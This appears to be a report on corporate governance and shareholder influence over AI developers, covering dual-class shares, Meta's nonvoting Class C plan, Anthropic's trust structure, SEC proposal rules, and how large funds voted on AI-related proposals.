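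Shareholders must make this estimate themselves because Meta doesn't publish results by class of share. A proposal reproduced in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* asked the company to start in 2027. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged other shareholders to support the proposal, and Glass Lewis reports that it came close to a majority when all shares are counted equally. The request for equal votes was also fairly mild. The text in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* recommends phasing out the extra votes within seven years, or another period the board can justify.

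Founder control matters for catastrophic risk because a founder's wealth is usually concentrated in one company. In the earlier example of an economic collapse, such an owner would accept about 30 times as much risk as a universal owner. Dual-class shares leave the decision with the owner who has less financial reason for caution. Founders also want to stay alive, and may care about many things besides money.

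Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold 52.9% of Alphabet's votes, a smaller majority than Zuckerberg's at Meta. Each holds roughly half of that share, so neither has a majority alone. If they disagreed about a dangerous model, the other shareholders would decide the vote, and either founder would need about half of the outside votes to win.

Investors have some reason to accept founder control. *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Tian, 2026) notes that Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders used such power to fund bets that took a decade to pay off, while many other controllers used it to protect their own failures. Finance professor Jay Ritter compared technology companies that have gone public since 1980 with similar stocks. In the three years after listing, companies with dual-class shares beat those stocks by about 19 percentage points, while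 companies with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points. This may only show that founders of unusually promising companies can demand more votes. The comparison also covers only the returns on each company's own shares, and leaves out any harm the company does to the rest of a shareholder's portfolio.

### Meta's nonvoting shares

A founder's share of the votes normally shrinks as a company grows, because the company issues new shares to raise money and pay employees. AI makes this more likely because data centres are expensive. According to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026), Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling shares before Zuckerberg lost his voting majority. Meta has now found a way to raise more than that without weakening his control.

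Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) describes a new Class C share with no vote. Meta will give every shareholder one Class C share for each share they own. The plan takes effect on 19 January 2027. No shareholder's proportion of the votes or profits changes on that day, but Meta can afterwards sell Class C shares to raise money, pay staff or buy companies, and expects to sell them from time to time.

Meta held no shareholder meeting on the plan. Seven holding companies that belong to Zuckerberg and his wife had 56.1% of the votes, and on 20 October 2026 they approved it in writing. This was the only shareholder approval that Delaware law required. (The 56.1% covers only the companies that signed, which is probably why it is lower than the 60.8% that Glass Lewis gives for the annual meeting in May.)

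The plan also lets Zuckerberg sell shares and keep his votes. Under the limits in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), he may freely sell 20% of the Class C shares he receives. For each of the rest that he sells, he must generally also sell a voting share or convert one of his ten-vote shares into a one-vote share. As long as he stays on the executive team or serves as full-time executive chair, another 2.5% of the original Class C shares become free of this restriction each quarter, so all of them would be free after eight years.

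Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta. If a Class C share is worth as much as a voting share, half of his stake will be in Class C after the plan takes effect. Selling the 20% of his Class C shares that he can sell immediately would reduce his stake to 11.7%. Selling all of them by 2035 would reduce it to 6.5%, before counting any new shares that Meta issues, and he would still have the same majority of the votes. If he put the proceeds into an index fund, his interests could move a little closer to those of a universal owner, because he would have less to gain from Meta and more to lose elsewhere.

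Meta defends the plan partly on the grounds that a special committee of independent directors recommended it unanimously. The board also argues that the plan lets Meta raise money without diluting anyone's votes. The board also notes that Zuckerberg receives no salary or share awards, which it considers unnecessary because he already owns so much of the company. Any further Class C dividends under the agreement depend on what Meta calls "extraordinary stock price targets".

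Critics point out that outside shareholders never had a separate vote. Libbey (2026) writes in *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote* that the independent directors asked for terms that would eventually have ended Zuckerberg's special control, and that he refused. The agreement still stands, though part of the original motive for it is gone. Zuckerberg had considered leaving California over a proposed 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, which voters rejected in November.

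Outside shareholders opposed earlier plans of this kind. In 2012, more than 85% of the votes cast with Google's ordinary shares went against creating nonvoting shares. In 2016, more than 70% of the Facebook shares without a conflict of interest were voted against a similar plan. The founders' votes carried both proposals. Shareholders then sued both companies. Google settled and issued the nonvoting shares in 2014, while Facebook dropped its plan in September 2017, five days before the trial.

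A court may therefore give outside shareholders more power than their votes do. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reported a new suit in October 2026. The plaintiffs, who include union pension funds according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*, want the Delaware Court of Chancery to halt the plan. But the suit is about whether the plan is fair to Meta's shareholders, and winning would only stop the plaintiffs' position from getting worse.

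### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has the most elaborate structure of the listed developers. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The public can buy only Class A shares, which have one vote each.

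All the Class A shares together can never carry more than 49.9% of the votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any ...". The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.7 billion in total. Buyers in the November offering received 1.13 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), or about 6% of the company. The founders would therefore have more votes than those buyers even without the Class F share.

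Outside shareholders might still have influence if the founders disagreed. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's Class A shares. The Class F share also disappears if the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Neither event would affect the trust, whose share has no expiry date.

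A universal owner may have no reason to regret this arrangement. Trustees who own no shares have no financial reason to discount harm to the public, whereas a universal owner counts only the harm that reaches its portfolio. But nobody can be sure how the trustees would act if caution threatened Anthropic's survival. The four current trustees have other careers, a fifth seat is empty, and publicly held shares give investors no say over them.

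Anthropic's shareholders have one further tool because the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue to enforce this duty if they hold 2% of the company or, once it is listed, $2 million worth of shares. A medium-sized pension fund could easily qualify. But directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. A court would probably intervene only if the board had hardly considered the risk of catastrophe.

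OpenAI gives investors even less influence. It is also a public benefit corporation (since October 2025), but the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove its directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. As of 4 December 2026, a stock market listing was still only a possibility, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), so index funds own part of OpenAI only through companies such as Microsoft.

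### SpaceX and the Chinese developers

xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June. Musk's shares carry extra votes, so other shareholders cannot replace the board. They also can't judge xAI separately, because its shares come bundled with a rocket maker and a satellite network. An investor who thinks that xAI is reckless and that the satellites are excellent can only hold or sell the whole package.

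Control of Chinese developers varies more. Tencent gives every share one vote, and its largest shareholder is the Dutch investment company Prosus. A group of senior managers at Alibaba can nominate most of its directors, and Baidu's founder holds shares with extra votes. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek and ByteDance were still private then, so index funds could not buy their shares.

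Foreign investors in Alibaba or Baidu usually own shares in a Cayman Islands holding company, which has contracts with the Chinese businesses instead of owning all of them. In a dispute with management, these investors would depend on Chinese courts to enforce those contracts. The Chinese government has far more influence over these companies than any foreign pension fund does. When shareholders in the United States campaign for a slowdown, American managers can therefore reply that it would only help Chinese rivals that the same shareholders cannot restrain.

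### Buying a stake before the listing

Some asset owners invest directly in developers that are still private. In September 2025, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, the Qatar Investment Authority and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan took part in a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic. The Qatari fund and Oman's sovereign fund had invested in xAI the year before, and Abu Dhabi's state-backed investor MGX has invested in both OpenAI and xAI.

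Unlike a buyer on the stock market, a private investor can ask for a seat on the board, regular internal reports or a veto over certain decisions. In principle, a pension fund could make its investment conditional on an independent safety audit. Kemp and colleagues think investors have the most influence when a developer is raising money privately.

Diversified owners have limited power to withhold money from Anthropic because so many others want to invest. Its share sale in November 2026, together with a private placement of nonvoting shares to chip makers and other technology companies, raised $119.5 billion. A pension fund that refused to invest $1 billion would have withheld less than 1% of that. A large group of funds could have withheld more, but other buyers might have replaced them at a slightly lower price. Nearly all of the money went to Anthropic, so it may not need to raise more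 from investors for some time.

Sovereign funds also have their own motives. The Gulf states want data centres and access to advanced AI, so their funds may value a good relationship with a developer more than a stricter safety policy. American asset owners can hardly use this route in China, because US Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 bar Americans from funding private Chinese companies that train the largest models. The rules exempt listed shares.

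### Getting a proposal onto the ballot

At companies where outsiders have votes, shareholders can also place proposals on the ballot that the company sends to all its owners. A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, has allowed this since 1942. The current version, Rule 14a-8, is open to anyone who has held $25,000 of shares for a year, or $2,000 for three years. Directors may usually ignore a proposal that passes, but they risk annoying the shareholders who elect them.

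A company may leave out a shareholder proposal on certain grounds, such as that it concerns ordinary business. Until 2025, companies usually asked the SEC's staff to confirm that they had a good reason. On 17 November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop judging most of these requests during the coming annual meeting season, citing the large amount of guidance they had already published and a lack of resources after that autumn's government shutdown. Companies that declared they had a reasonable basis could still get a "no objection" letter, but it no longer meant that anyone at the SEC had examined their argument.

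*The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies did not exclude shareholder proposals at a materially higher rate, partly because they worried that shareholders would sue. Many investors had feared that companies would now throw out any proposal they disliked. But shareholders submitted only about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 in 2025.

Amazon seems to have benefited more than most companies. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed with it on five, shareholders withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Glass Lewis attributes much of the difference to the lack of review. Meta did not try to exclude any proposals in 2026 and Alphabet filed only one exclusion notice, perhaps because their founders could defeat any proposal on the ballot.

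On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. State law and each company's bylaws would then determine whether shareholders can make proposals, and boards can often change the bylaws without a shareholder vote. If investors raised a matter without the company's help, a second change would let management vote on it for every shareholder who returned the company's ballot card, unless the shareholder had ticked a box to prevent this.

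The SEC argues that Congress never gave it the power to make the rule, because the statute covers what companies disclose, not what shareholders may vote on. It also expects companies to save $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal. Commissioner Hester Peirce has complained that shareholders as a group pay for proposals that aren't meant to make the company more valuable, and has suggested that anyone who submits one should have a meaningful stake.

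McRitchie (2026), among others, makes the case against in *Lobby Day*, a set of talking points for meetings with members of Congress. James McRitchie was the plaintiff in the suit against Meta's directors and has submitted many proposals himself. He objects that the SEC counted the rule's costs but put no dollar value on its benefits. He cites Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who found that a company's shares rise by about 1.3% when a proposal on corporate governance passes. At a company worth $3 billion, one such rise would equal the whole saving the SEC expects in a year.

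This is a good argument for governance proposals, such as making directors easier to replace. It applies less to proposals on AI, none of which had won a majority by the middle of 2026. Those proposals are probably useful mainly because they make a company answer a question in public and show its board how many investors are worried. A universal owner would also lose these benefits if the rule were removed, and the SEC's estimate doesn't include them.

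The change would affect even index funds that never submit proposals. The Big Three mostly vote on proposals from others, often small campaign groups that couldn't afford to send their own ballots to millions of shareholders. A big pension fund could afford to, but it would pay the whole cost of a benefit that every other investor would share.

If states fill the gap, they might restrict shareholder proposals. Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment* reports that investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom" among states such as Delaware and Texas. A 2025 law in Texas, where SpaceX is based, lets listed companies in the state accept proposals only from shareholders who own $1 million of shares or 3% of the votes, and who seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes.

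The SEC stopped taking comments on 20 November 2026. It had not adopted the change by the start of December, though McRitchie thinks a final vote could come before the 2027 annual meeting season.

### Pressure from large fund managers

Fund managers can also meet a company's executives in private, which is often more useful than a public vote. But if the Big Three press too hard, they can face stricter disclosure requirements. Anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed American company must report it to the SEC. Passive investors can use a short form called Schedule 13G. An investor who wants to influence control of the company must use Schedule 13D, which requires details of its plans and prompt updates whenever they change. A hedge fund with ten holdings can manage this, but it is very burdensome for a manager that owns more than 5% of thousands of companies.

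In February 2025 the SEC's staff narrowed what a passive investor may do. A manager can still explain its views and how they affect its votes. But if it tells a board that it will oppose the directors unless they adopt a particular policy, it may have to switch to the longer disclosure form. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting with companies while they worked out what this meant. According to Zepralka and colleagues, many passive investors changed how they deal with management and may also change how they vote.

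The guidance has a reasonable purpose, since a manager with 8% of a company can pressure its board, and other shareholders should arguably know when it does. But the guidance also discourages universal owners from using their strongest tool, a specific request backed by a threat to vote against directors. BlackRock can tell Microsoft that it worries about AI safety, but it takes a legal risk if it says which safety test it wants and what will happen if Microsoft refuses.

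Asset owners have more freedom, because few of them own 5% of any large company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds about 1.5% of the average listed company worldwide. That is well below the threshold, so the fund can tell a board exactly what it wants and announce its votes in advance. The rule therefore restricts the managers with the most votes more than it restricts other shareholders.

Investors who approach several competitors also face antitrust risk. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, claiming that the managers used their stakes in competing coal producers, along with public climate pledges, to make the producers cut output, and that this raised the price of electricity. The managers deny that they agreed to restrict coal. They argue that they held the shares as passive investments and that the producers decided for themselves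 how much to mine.

The federal competition authorities sided with the states on important points of law in May 2025. That August, a federal judge in Texas let most of the case continue. The judge found the claims plausible enough to examine but did not decide whether the managers broke the law.

A request that all AI developers delay their next models would look rather similar, and safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. An investor takes less legal risk by asking each developer separately for better tests and more disclosure, neither of which limits how much anyone sells.

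Investors also depend on voting advice that may become harder to get. A fund with thousands of holdings cannot study every ballot, so many follow the recommendations of firms such as Glass Lewis. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on these firms, accusing them of promoting "radical politically-motivated agendas". A month later, a senior SEC official questioned whether managers who routinely follow the firms' standard advice are meeting their duty to clients. If managers respond by voting with the board whenever they lack time to investigate, unusual proposals about AI will probably lose the most support.

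### Why selling is a weak threat

Unlike ordinary shareholders, an index fund can't sell its shares in a company because it dislikes how the company behaves, so the company's managers know the fund will still be a shareholder next year whatever they do. If a developer joins the index, the fund has to buy its shares even if it considers the developer reckless.

A pension fund can switch to an index that excludes AI developers, but because these companies are so large, it risks earning much less than the market. Suppose the excluded companies make up 20% of the market and rise by 10 percentage points more than the rest in a year. The fund then earns 2 points less than the market. For a fund with $300 billion in assets, that is a shortfall of about $6 billion, which its trustees would have to explain to members.

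A fund that sells its shares in a developer also loses its votes, but a catastrophe would hurt its other holdings just as much. Because the fund no longer gains from a risky release, it has more reason to want restraint, yet it can no longer vote for it. The buyer may well be a technology fund that cares less about the rest of the economy.

A large enough sale could still hurt a developer by lowering its share price. Many AI companies pay staff partly in shares, so a lower price makes it more expensive to hire and keep researchers. But other investors would buy once the shares looked cheap, which would limit the fall. A threat to sell would be more credible against a developer that urgently needed to raise money, particularly if many large funds refused to buy its shares at any price.

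### What director elections could still do

Director elections are the only shareholder votes that boards of widely held companies can't treat as advice. Since 2022, SEC rules have required both sides in a contested election to list all the candidates on their ballots, so shareholders can support one challenger without replacing the whole board. An investor could nominate a director with expertise in AI safety at Microsoft or Amazon, as Engine No. 1 nominated directors with energy experience at Exxon.

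The Big Three would probably decide the outcome. If they hold 20% of a company's shares and 85% of all shares vote, they cast about 24% of the votes. The challenger needs only about 35% of the remaining votes for a majority if all three support it, and about 65% if all three oppose it.

A challenger who nominates a director would have to convince fund managers that the change would be good for the company itself. That is easier if the developer has just suffered an accident or a large lawsuit than if the risks it takes have turned out well so far. The passive-investor rules discourage a manager from using its vote as a threat, but they leave it free to vote for someone else's candidate. One new director can't stop a release, but can see internal safety reports and ask for an outside review. The seat would give diversified owners information that they otherwise lack.

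When no rival candidate stands, shareholders can vote against the existing directors. At most large American companies, a director who fails to win a majority has to offer to resign, though the board may refuse the offer. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' votes ensure that directors win. Still, a board might find it uncomfortable if nearly all the outside votes went against the director responsible for overseeing AI. By the earlier formula, a reported 35% vote against a Meta director would mean that about 89% of outside votes opposed that director.

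## How have index funds and pension funds voted and engaged on AI?

Index funds and pension funds have mostly voted against shareholder proposals on AI, and average support at the largest technology companies has fallen since 2024. The more popular proposals concerned surveillance, workers, climate targets and the data that companies use to train models. Shareholders do not seem to have voted on any proposal about loss of control, dangerous capabilities or human extinction. In 2025 the two largest index fund managers backed hardly any proposals on social issues. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has backed several AI proposals, though none that dealt with catastrophe. Private meetings with companies may have achieved more, but there is little evidence that they have made developers more careful with dangerous models.

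### Why average support fell

Glass Lewis tracks AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, where most votes on the subject have taken place. Average support at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

The last of these falls is mostly due to a change in the mix of proposals. At least four proposals came up in both 2025 and 2026. Support for a report on training data went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta. Support for a report on data centres and climate targets went from 20.1% to 18.4% at Amazon and from 8.2% to 7.3% at Alphabet. Average support for the four barely changed, from 12.6% in 2025 to 12.1% in 2026.

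Some of the newer proposals were very unpopular. One asking Amazon to set up a council of workers to advise on AI received 0.001% of the votes. If the 2026 average of 7.6% covers ten proposals, leaving that one out would raise it to about 8.4%. The average omits proposals that never reached the ballot. Amazon moved to exclude seven in 2026, and Minerva Analytics' *Amazon Shareholder Proposals* lists AI among their subjects. Similar proposals had earlier won solid support at Amazon.

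The fall in support since 2024 looks more real. That year the campaign group Open MIC and its partners filed proposals asking Alphabet and Meta to report on the risk that generative AI spreads misinformation. By Open MIC's count, 45.7% of independent shareholders' votes at Alphabet and 53.6% at Meta supported the proposals. In 2026 a different investor put a proposal on AI misinformation to Alphabet's shareholders. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data company, estimates that 28.6% of outside votes supported it. The two Alphabet proposals were worded differently and the estimates may use different methods, but the gap between 45.7% and 28.6% is large.

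The Alphabet estimates exclude the votes of all ten-vote shares, on the assumption that they were all cast with the board. Estimated outside support is then about three times the official figure. The earlier rule of thumb excludes only the founders' votes and gives about twice the official figure.

Support for AI proposals has fallen, but AI may not be the main reason, because support for social and environmental proposals has fallen across the American market. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* presents research by ISS, which advises investors on voting. ISS found that support for AI proposals had fallen less sharply than support for social and environmental proposals in general, except for the few AI proposals about the environment.

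### What the proposals asked for

The table sorts the main proposals by subject. The percentages include founders' votes, which pull down the totals at Alphabet and Meta.

| Subject | What shareholders voted on | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | A report on the risk that AI spreads false information | Microsoft 21% (2023), Alphabet 9.3% (2026) |
| Training data | A report on how the company oversees the data it uses for AI | Microsoft 13.4% (2025), Alphabet 12.3% and Meta 10.2% (2026) |
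| Surveillance and war | A report on how governments and other customers might misuse AI and cloud services | Microsoft 26.3% (2025), Alphabet 6.0% (2026) |
| Workers | At Apple, a report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines; at Amazon, a workers' council on AI | Apple 37.5% (2024), Amazon 0.001% (2026) |
| Energy and climate | A report on how data centres affect climate targets | Amazon 18.4%, Alphabet 7.4%, Meta 6.9% (2026) |
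| Board oversight | Formal responsibility for AI in the audit committee's charter | Alphabet 3.7% (2026) |
| Political bias | A report on AI bias against religious or political views | Microsoft 0.7% (2025) |
| Loss of control, dangerous capabilities, extinction | Nothing | No known vote |

Microsoft's latest completed annual meeting was in December 2025. Besides the proposals in the table, a proposal for a report on running data centres in countries with serious human rights problems received 27.5% support, while one for a report on AI tools for oil and gas production received only 8.8% (Microsoft, 2025).

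The proposal on misuse by customers followed press reports that an Israeli military intelligence unit had used Microsoft's cloud to store mass surveillance data on Palestinians. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) criticizes Microsoft's first review for missing this and its second for finding it only after journalists had. Microsoft's shareholders will vote on the proposal again on 8 December 2026. The filers now own more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million a year earlier but still a tiny fraction of the company.

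At Alphabet, more than 40 investors led by Zevin Asset Management made a similar request for a report on whether gaps in the company's oversight could let governments use its products for surveillance, censorship and targeting. One of their examples was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. In June 2026, the proposal received 6.0% of all votes and an estimated 18.5% of outside votes.

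The campaign mostly relied on arguments about Alphabet's own value. Nolan (2026), in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, quotes an investor at Azzad Asset Management who feared that such contracts would put off talented recruits and so lower the value of the investment. That would worry someone who owned only Alphabet shares just as much as a universal owner. Investors can care about both Alphabet's value and the rest of their portfolios, but the argument about Alphabet is probably more persuasive to its directors.

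The proposals on training data came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, and concerned the risks to the company and to "public welfare" from using other people's data improperly. They had more support from outside shareholders than any other AI proposals at both Alphabet and Meta, with an estimated 37.6% at Alphabet. Investors evidently do not reject every proposal from conservative groups, although they gave almost no support to the proposals on political bias.

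The request about board oversight did much worse, although it could have covered catastrophic risks. SHARE (2026), a Canadian group that represents pension funds and other investors, filed it jointly with Parnassus Investments and the Danish pension fund PFA. They asked Alphabet to have its audit committee oversee the responsible development and use of AI. Their examples of harm included secret recordings by a voice assistant and chatbots that had allegedly hurt children.

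Alphabet replied that its board already had technical expertise and had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. That committee met once before the end of the year. The proposal received 3.7% of all votes, or about 11.5% of outside votes. Because support across all votes was below 5%, the current SEC rule lets Alphabet leave a repeat of the proposal off its ballot for a while, even if support among outside shareholders grows.

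### No known vote on catastrophic risk

Mishra lists the subjects of AI proposals that American shareholders voted on between 2022 and mid-2025, including child safety, water, advertising, copyright and the effects of automation on workers. The list does not include loss of control, dangerous capabilities or extinction, and the closest subject is weapons development. Nothing on these risks appeared on Microsoft's ballot in December 2025, or on Alphabet's or Meta's in 2026.

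Some proposals were more relevant to catastrophic AI risk than their titles suggest. In June 2026 the pension plan of the United Church of Canada asked the e-commerce company Shopify to adopt an AI policy. The Canadian Press' *Shopify shareholders shoot down proposal to create AI policy* (2026) reports that the plan's concerns included manipulation and mistaken transactions by AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf). Shopify's board called the idea "entirely dissonant" with how the company builds and governs technology, and shareholders rejected it. The proposal's connection to catastrophic risk is still limited, because an agent that orders the wrong goods is far less dangerous than one that its developer can't shut down, and Shopify doesn't train frontier models.

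The filers' interests probably explain much of this pattern. Religious investors, unions, climate funds and conservative groups submit most of the proposals, and they ask about the AI issues closest to their other work. A universal owner could submit a proposal about catastrophic risk, but large funds rarely submit proposals on any subject.

Companies also tell investors little about these risks. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks, and compared the results with the judgements of 272 experts. The experts thought some of the worst harms by 2030 would come from AI with dangerous capabilities and from developers racing each other at the expense of safety. Almost no company acknowledged either risk. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged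 discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

A company may work hard on a risk it never mentions, so these figures do not measure how careful developers are. The study also left out developers that were not publicly listed at the time, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish a lot about catastrophic risks. But an investor who relies on company reports when voting would learn more about biased hiring software than about the possibility of losing control of AI.

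### How the Big Three voted

In the year to June 2025, Vanguard backed none of the 142 shareholder proposals on social issues that it voted on. BlackRock backed four of 153 (2.6%), and State Street backed 18 of 140 (12.9%). These figures come from Khaliq and Smith of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of investors that files many such proposals. The figures cover topics from workers' rights to diversity, and leave out proposals from groups that oppose social and environmental investing.

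Other managers were more willing to vote against company boards. Northern Trust backed 33.1% of social proposals and Nuveen 31.0%. Georgeson, a firm that advises companies on shareholder votes, reports somewhat higher support at Northern Trust (38.5%) and State Street (15.6%). The two sources probably classify some proposals differently, but in both counts Northern Trust backed social proposals more than twice as often as State Street.

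Vote totals can rule out some possibilities for how the Big Three voted on AI proposals. The three managers own roughly a fifth of Microsoft. About 6.3 billion shares were represented at its 2025 meeting, and a fifth of that is about 1.26 billion votes. The proposal on training data received only 684 million votes, so the three cannot all have voted all their shares for it.

The Big Three could probably have passed the Microsoft proposal on customers' misuse of AI. It received 1.34 billion votes in favor and 3.74 billion against. If all three voted against it, switching their votes would have raised support from 26% to about 51%. The vote would have been advisory, but Microsoft's board would have found it hard to ignore.

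A similar check is possible at Alphabet in 2026, where BlackRock held about 355 million votes, or 2.5% of the total. A proposal on AI and water use received 185 million votes in favor, so BlackRock can't have backed it with much more than half of its votes and most likely opposed it. The proposal on government use of Alphabet's technology received 744 million votes in favor, too many to rule out support from BlackRock.

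The Big Three also seldom vote against directors. In the year to June 2025, Vanguard supported 96.6% of the directors it voted on, BlackRock 94.2% and State Street 89.2%. At Microsoft's 2025 meeting, every director received at least 91.5% of the votes. Some shareholders may have voted against directors because of AI, but there is no sign of an organized effort to replace any director over it.

### How Norway's fund voted

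Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, publishes its votes five days before each meeting, according to its voting record, *Vår stemmegivning*. It also gives a reason for most votes against management, which makes its voting easier to study than the Big Three's.

| Meeting | NBIM voted for | NBIM voted against |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on operating in countries with human rights problems | Reports on misuse of AI by customers and on training data |
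| Alphabet, 2026 | Reports on customer data, including government use, and on AI misinformation | AI oversight by the audit committee; reports on training data, water and climate targets |
| Amazon, 2026 | | A report on data centres and climate targets |
| Meta, 2026 | Reports on human rights and on data protection in AI chatbots | Reports on training data and on data centres and climate targets |
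| Palantir, 2026 | An independent assessment of its human rights checks | |

NBIM supports a proposal if it thinks a company's reporting has a serious gap and the request is reasonable. This probably explains why it opposed a proposal at Microsoft for a report on misuse by customers but supported similar proposals at Alphabet and at Palantir, which sells data software to armies and police forces. At Palantir, 56% of non-insider votes backed a human rights assessment, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice.

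NBIM's reasons go beyond the usual concern for one company's profits. In explaining its votes at Meta and Alphabet, it writes that a board should account for the "broader environmental and social consequences" of a company's operations and products. A universal owner has a financial reason to hold this view. But NBIM opposed the reports on data centres and climate targets at all three companies, although climate change is the best-known example of harm that one company imposes on the rest of a portfolio. It thought the companies already managed or reported on the risk well enough.

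The same guidelines rule out proposals that appear to "impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods". On catastrophic risk, NBIM would therefore presumably oppose a demand that Alphabet delay its next model until it passes a named test. It might support a request for a report on the circumstances in which Alphabet would stop a release, if it thought the company's existing safety documents left the question open. Nobody has put such a proposal to a vote.

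Even a fund of this size can't change many results by itself. Fouche and Adomaitis report that Microsoft was NBIM's second-largest shareholding, after Nvidia. Skjeseth (*Norway*, 2025) puts the stake at 1.35%, worth about $50 billion. At 2025 turnout, switching NBIM's votes between for and against would have changed a proposal's support by about two percentage points.

NBIM has also become more selective, backing 73 sustainability proposals worldwide in 2025, down from 160 in 2024, according to IPE (2026). It rarely uses director elections to express views on AI. It supported every director at Alphabet in 2026, including both founders. At Meta it withheld its vote from only one director, John Elkann, because of his other commitments.

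### Published expectations and private meetings

Several large investors have told companies what they expect on AI. In 2023, NBIM published its views, asking boards to take responsibility for AI, be open about how they use it and manage its risks. Legal & General, a large British asset manager, has published similar expectations about governance, risk management and transparency. Mishra adds that many investors want companies to follow international guidelines, such as the OECD's AI principles. These expectations are broad enough that they could cover a model that helps people make biological weapons, but they do not commit investors to asking companies about that risk.

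The largest joint effort is the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, organized by the nonprofit World Benchmarking Alliance. By February 2024 its investors managed more than $8.5 trillion. They urge companies to adopt and publish ethical principles for AI. This request is much milder than Friedman's proposed compact, whose signatories would withhold capital.

A coalition's total assets can give a misleading impression of its power. Zevin's group at Alphabet managed $1.15 trillion, but its members said they directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares. With Alphabet worth $4.4 trillion, that is 0.05% of the company.

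The effects of private meetings are hard to judge because neither side usually publishes what was said. Investors may be partly responsible for a few public changes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal on board oversight with influencing Alphabet before the vote, since the company had created its new risk committee by then. SHARE describes the same reorganization as a step backwards, objecting that in October 2025 the board removed civil and human rights from the audit committee's duties and left no committee clearly responsible for them. In SHARE's account, the reorganization was a reason for the proposal rather than a concession to it.

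Microsoft published its first annual report on responsible AI in the spring of 2024, a few months after 21% of votes had supported the proposal on misinformation. Open MIC found the report encouraging. But Microsoft had promised the White House such a report in July 2023, before the vote, so shareholders can claim at most a little credit. Microsoft also disabled some of the services it provided to the Israeli military in 2025, after journalists had exposed the surveillance. Investors, employees and human rights groups had raised similar concerns.

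Investors have made a clearer gain on procedure. Holloway (2026) reports in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* that Microsoft agreed to keep accepting shareholder proposals even if the SEC abandons the federal rule on them. This protects one of the few ways outside shareholders could raise concerns about catastrophic risk at a company that trains large models.

None of these changes involved a developer delaying a model, running a stricter test for dangerous capabilities or agreeing to conditions for halting a release. Investors may have won such promises in private, but a developer that made one would have good reason to publicize it.

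### Fear of a crash is not fear of a catastrophe

Many pension funds worry about AI, but often because they think AI shares may be overpriced. John Graham, the chief executive of CPP Investments, which manages about C$793 billion for Canadian pensioners, said in May 2026 that the fund was "knowingly underweight" AI in its American shares. JBizNews' *Canada Pension Boss Warns On AI-Fueled Valuations As Stocks Keep Rising* (2026) adds that Graham found this "super painful" while the market kept rising. Aware Super, an Australian fund, has warned about AI companies that finance demand for each other's services. NBIM's stress tests, which estimate how much the fund would lose in a crisis, have included a collapse in AI share prices.

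A fund can protect itself against a crash, but not against extinction, by holding fewer AI shares, without asking any developer to behave differently. Fear of a crash may even lead a fund to help developers grow. CPP has invested in power generation, data centres and cooling systems, which it expects to hold their value whichever AI company wins. Developers also need these to train larger models.

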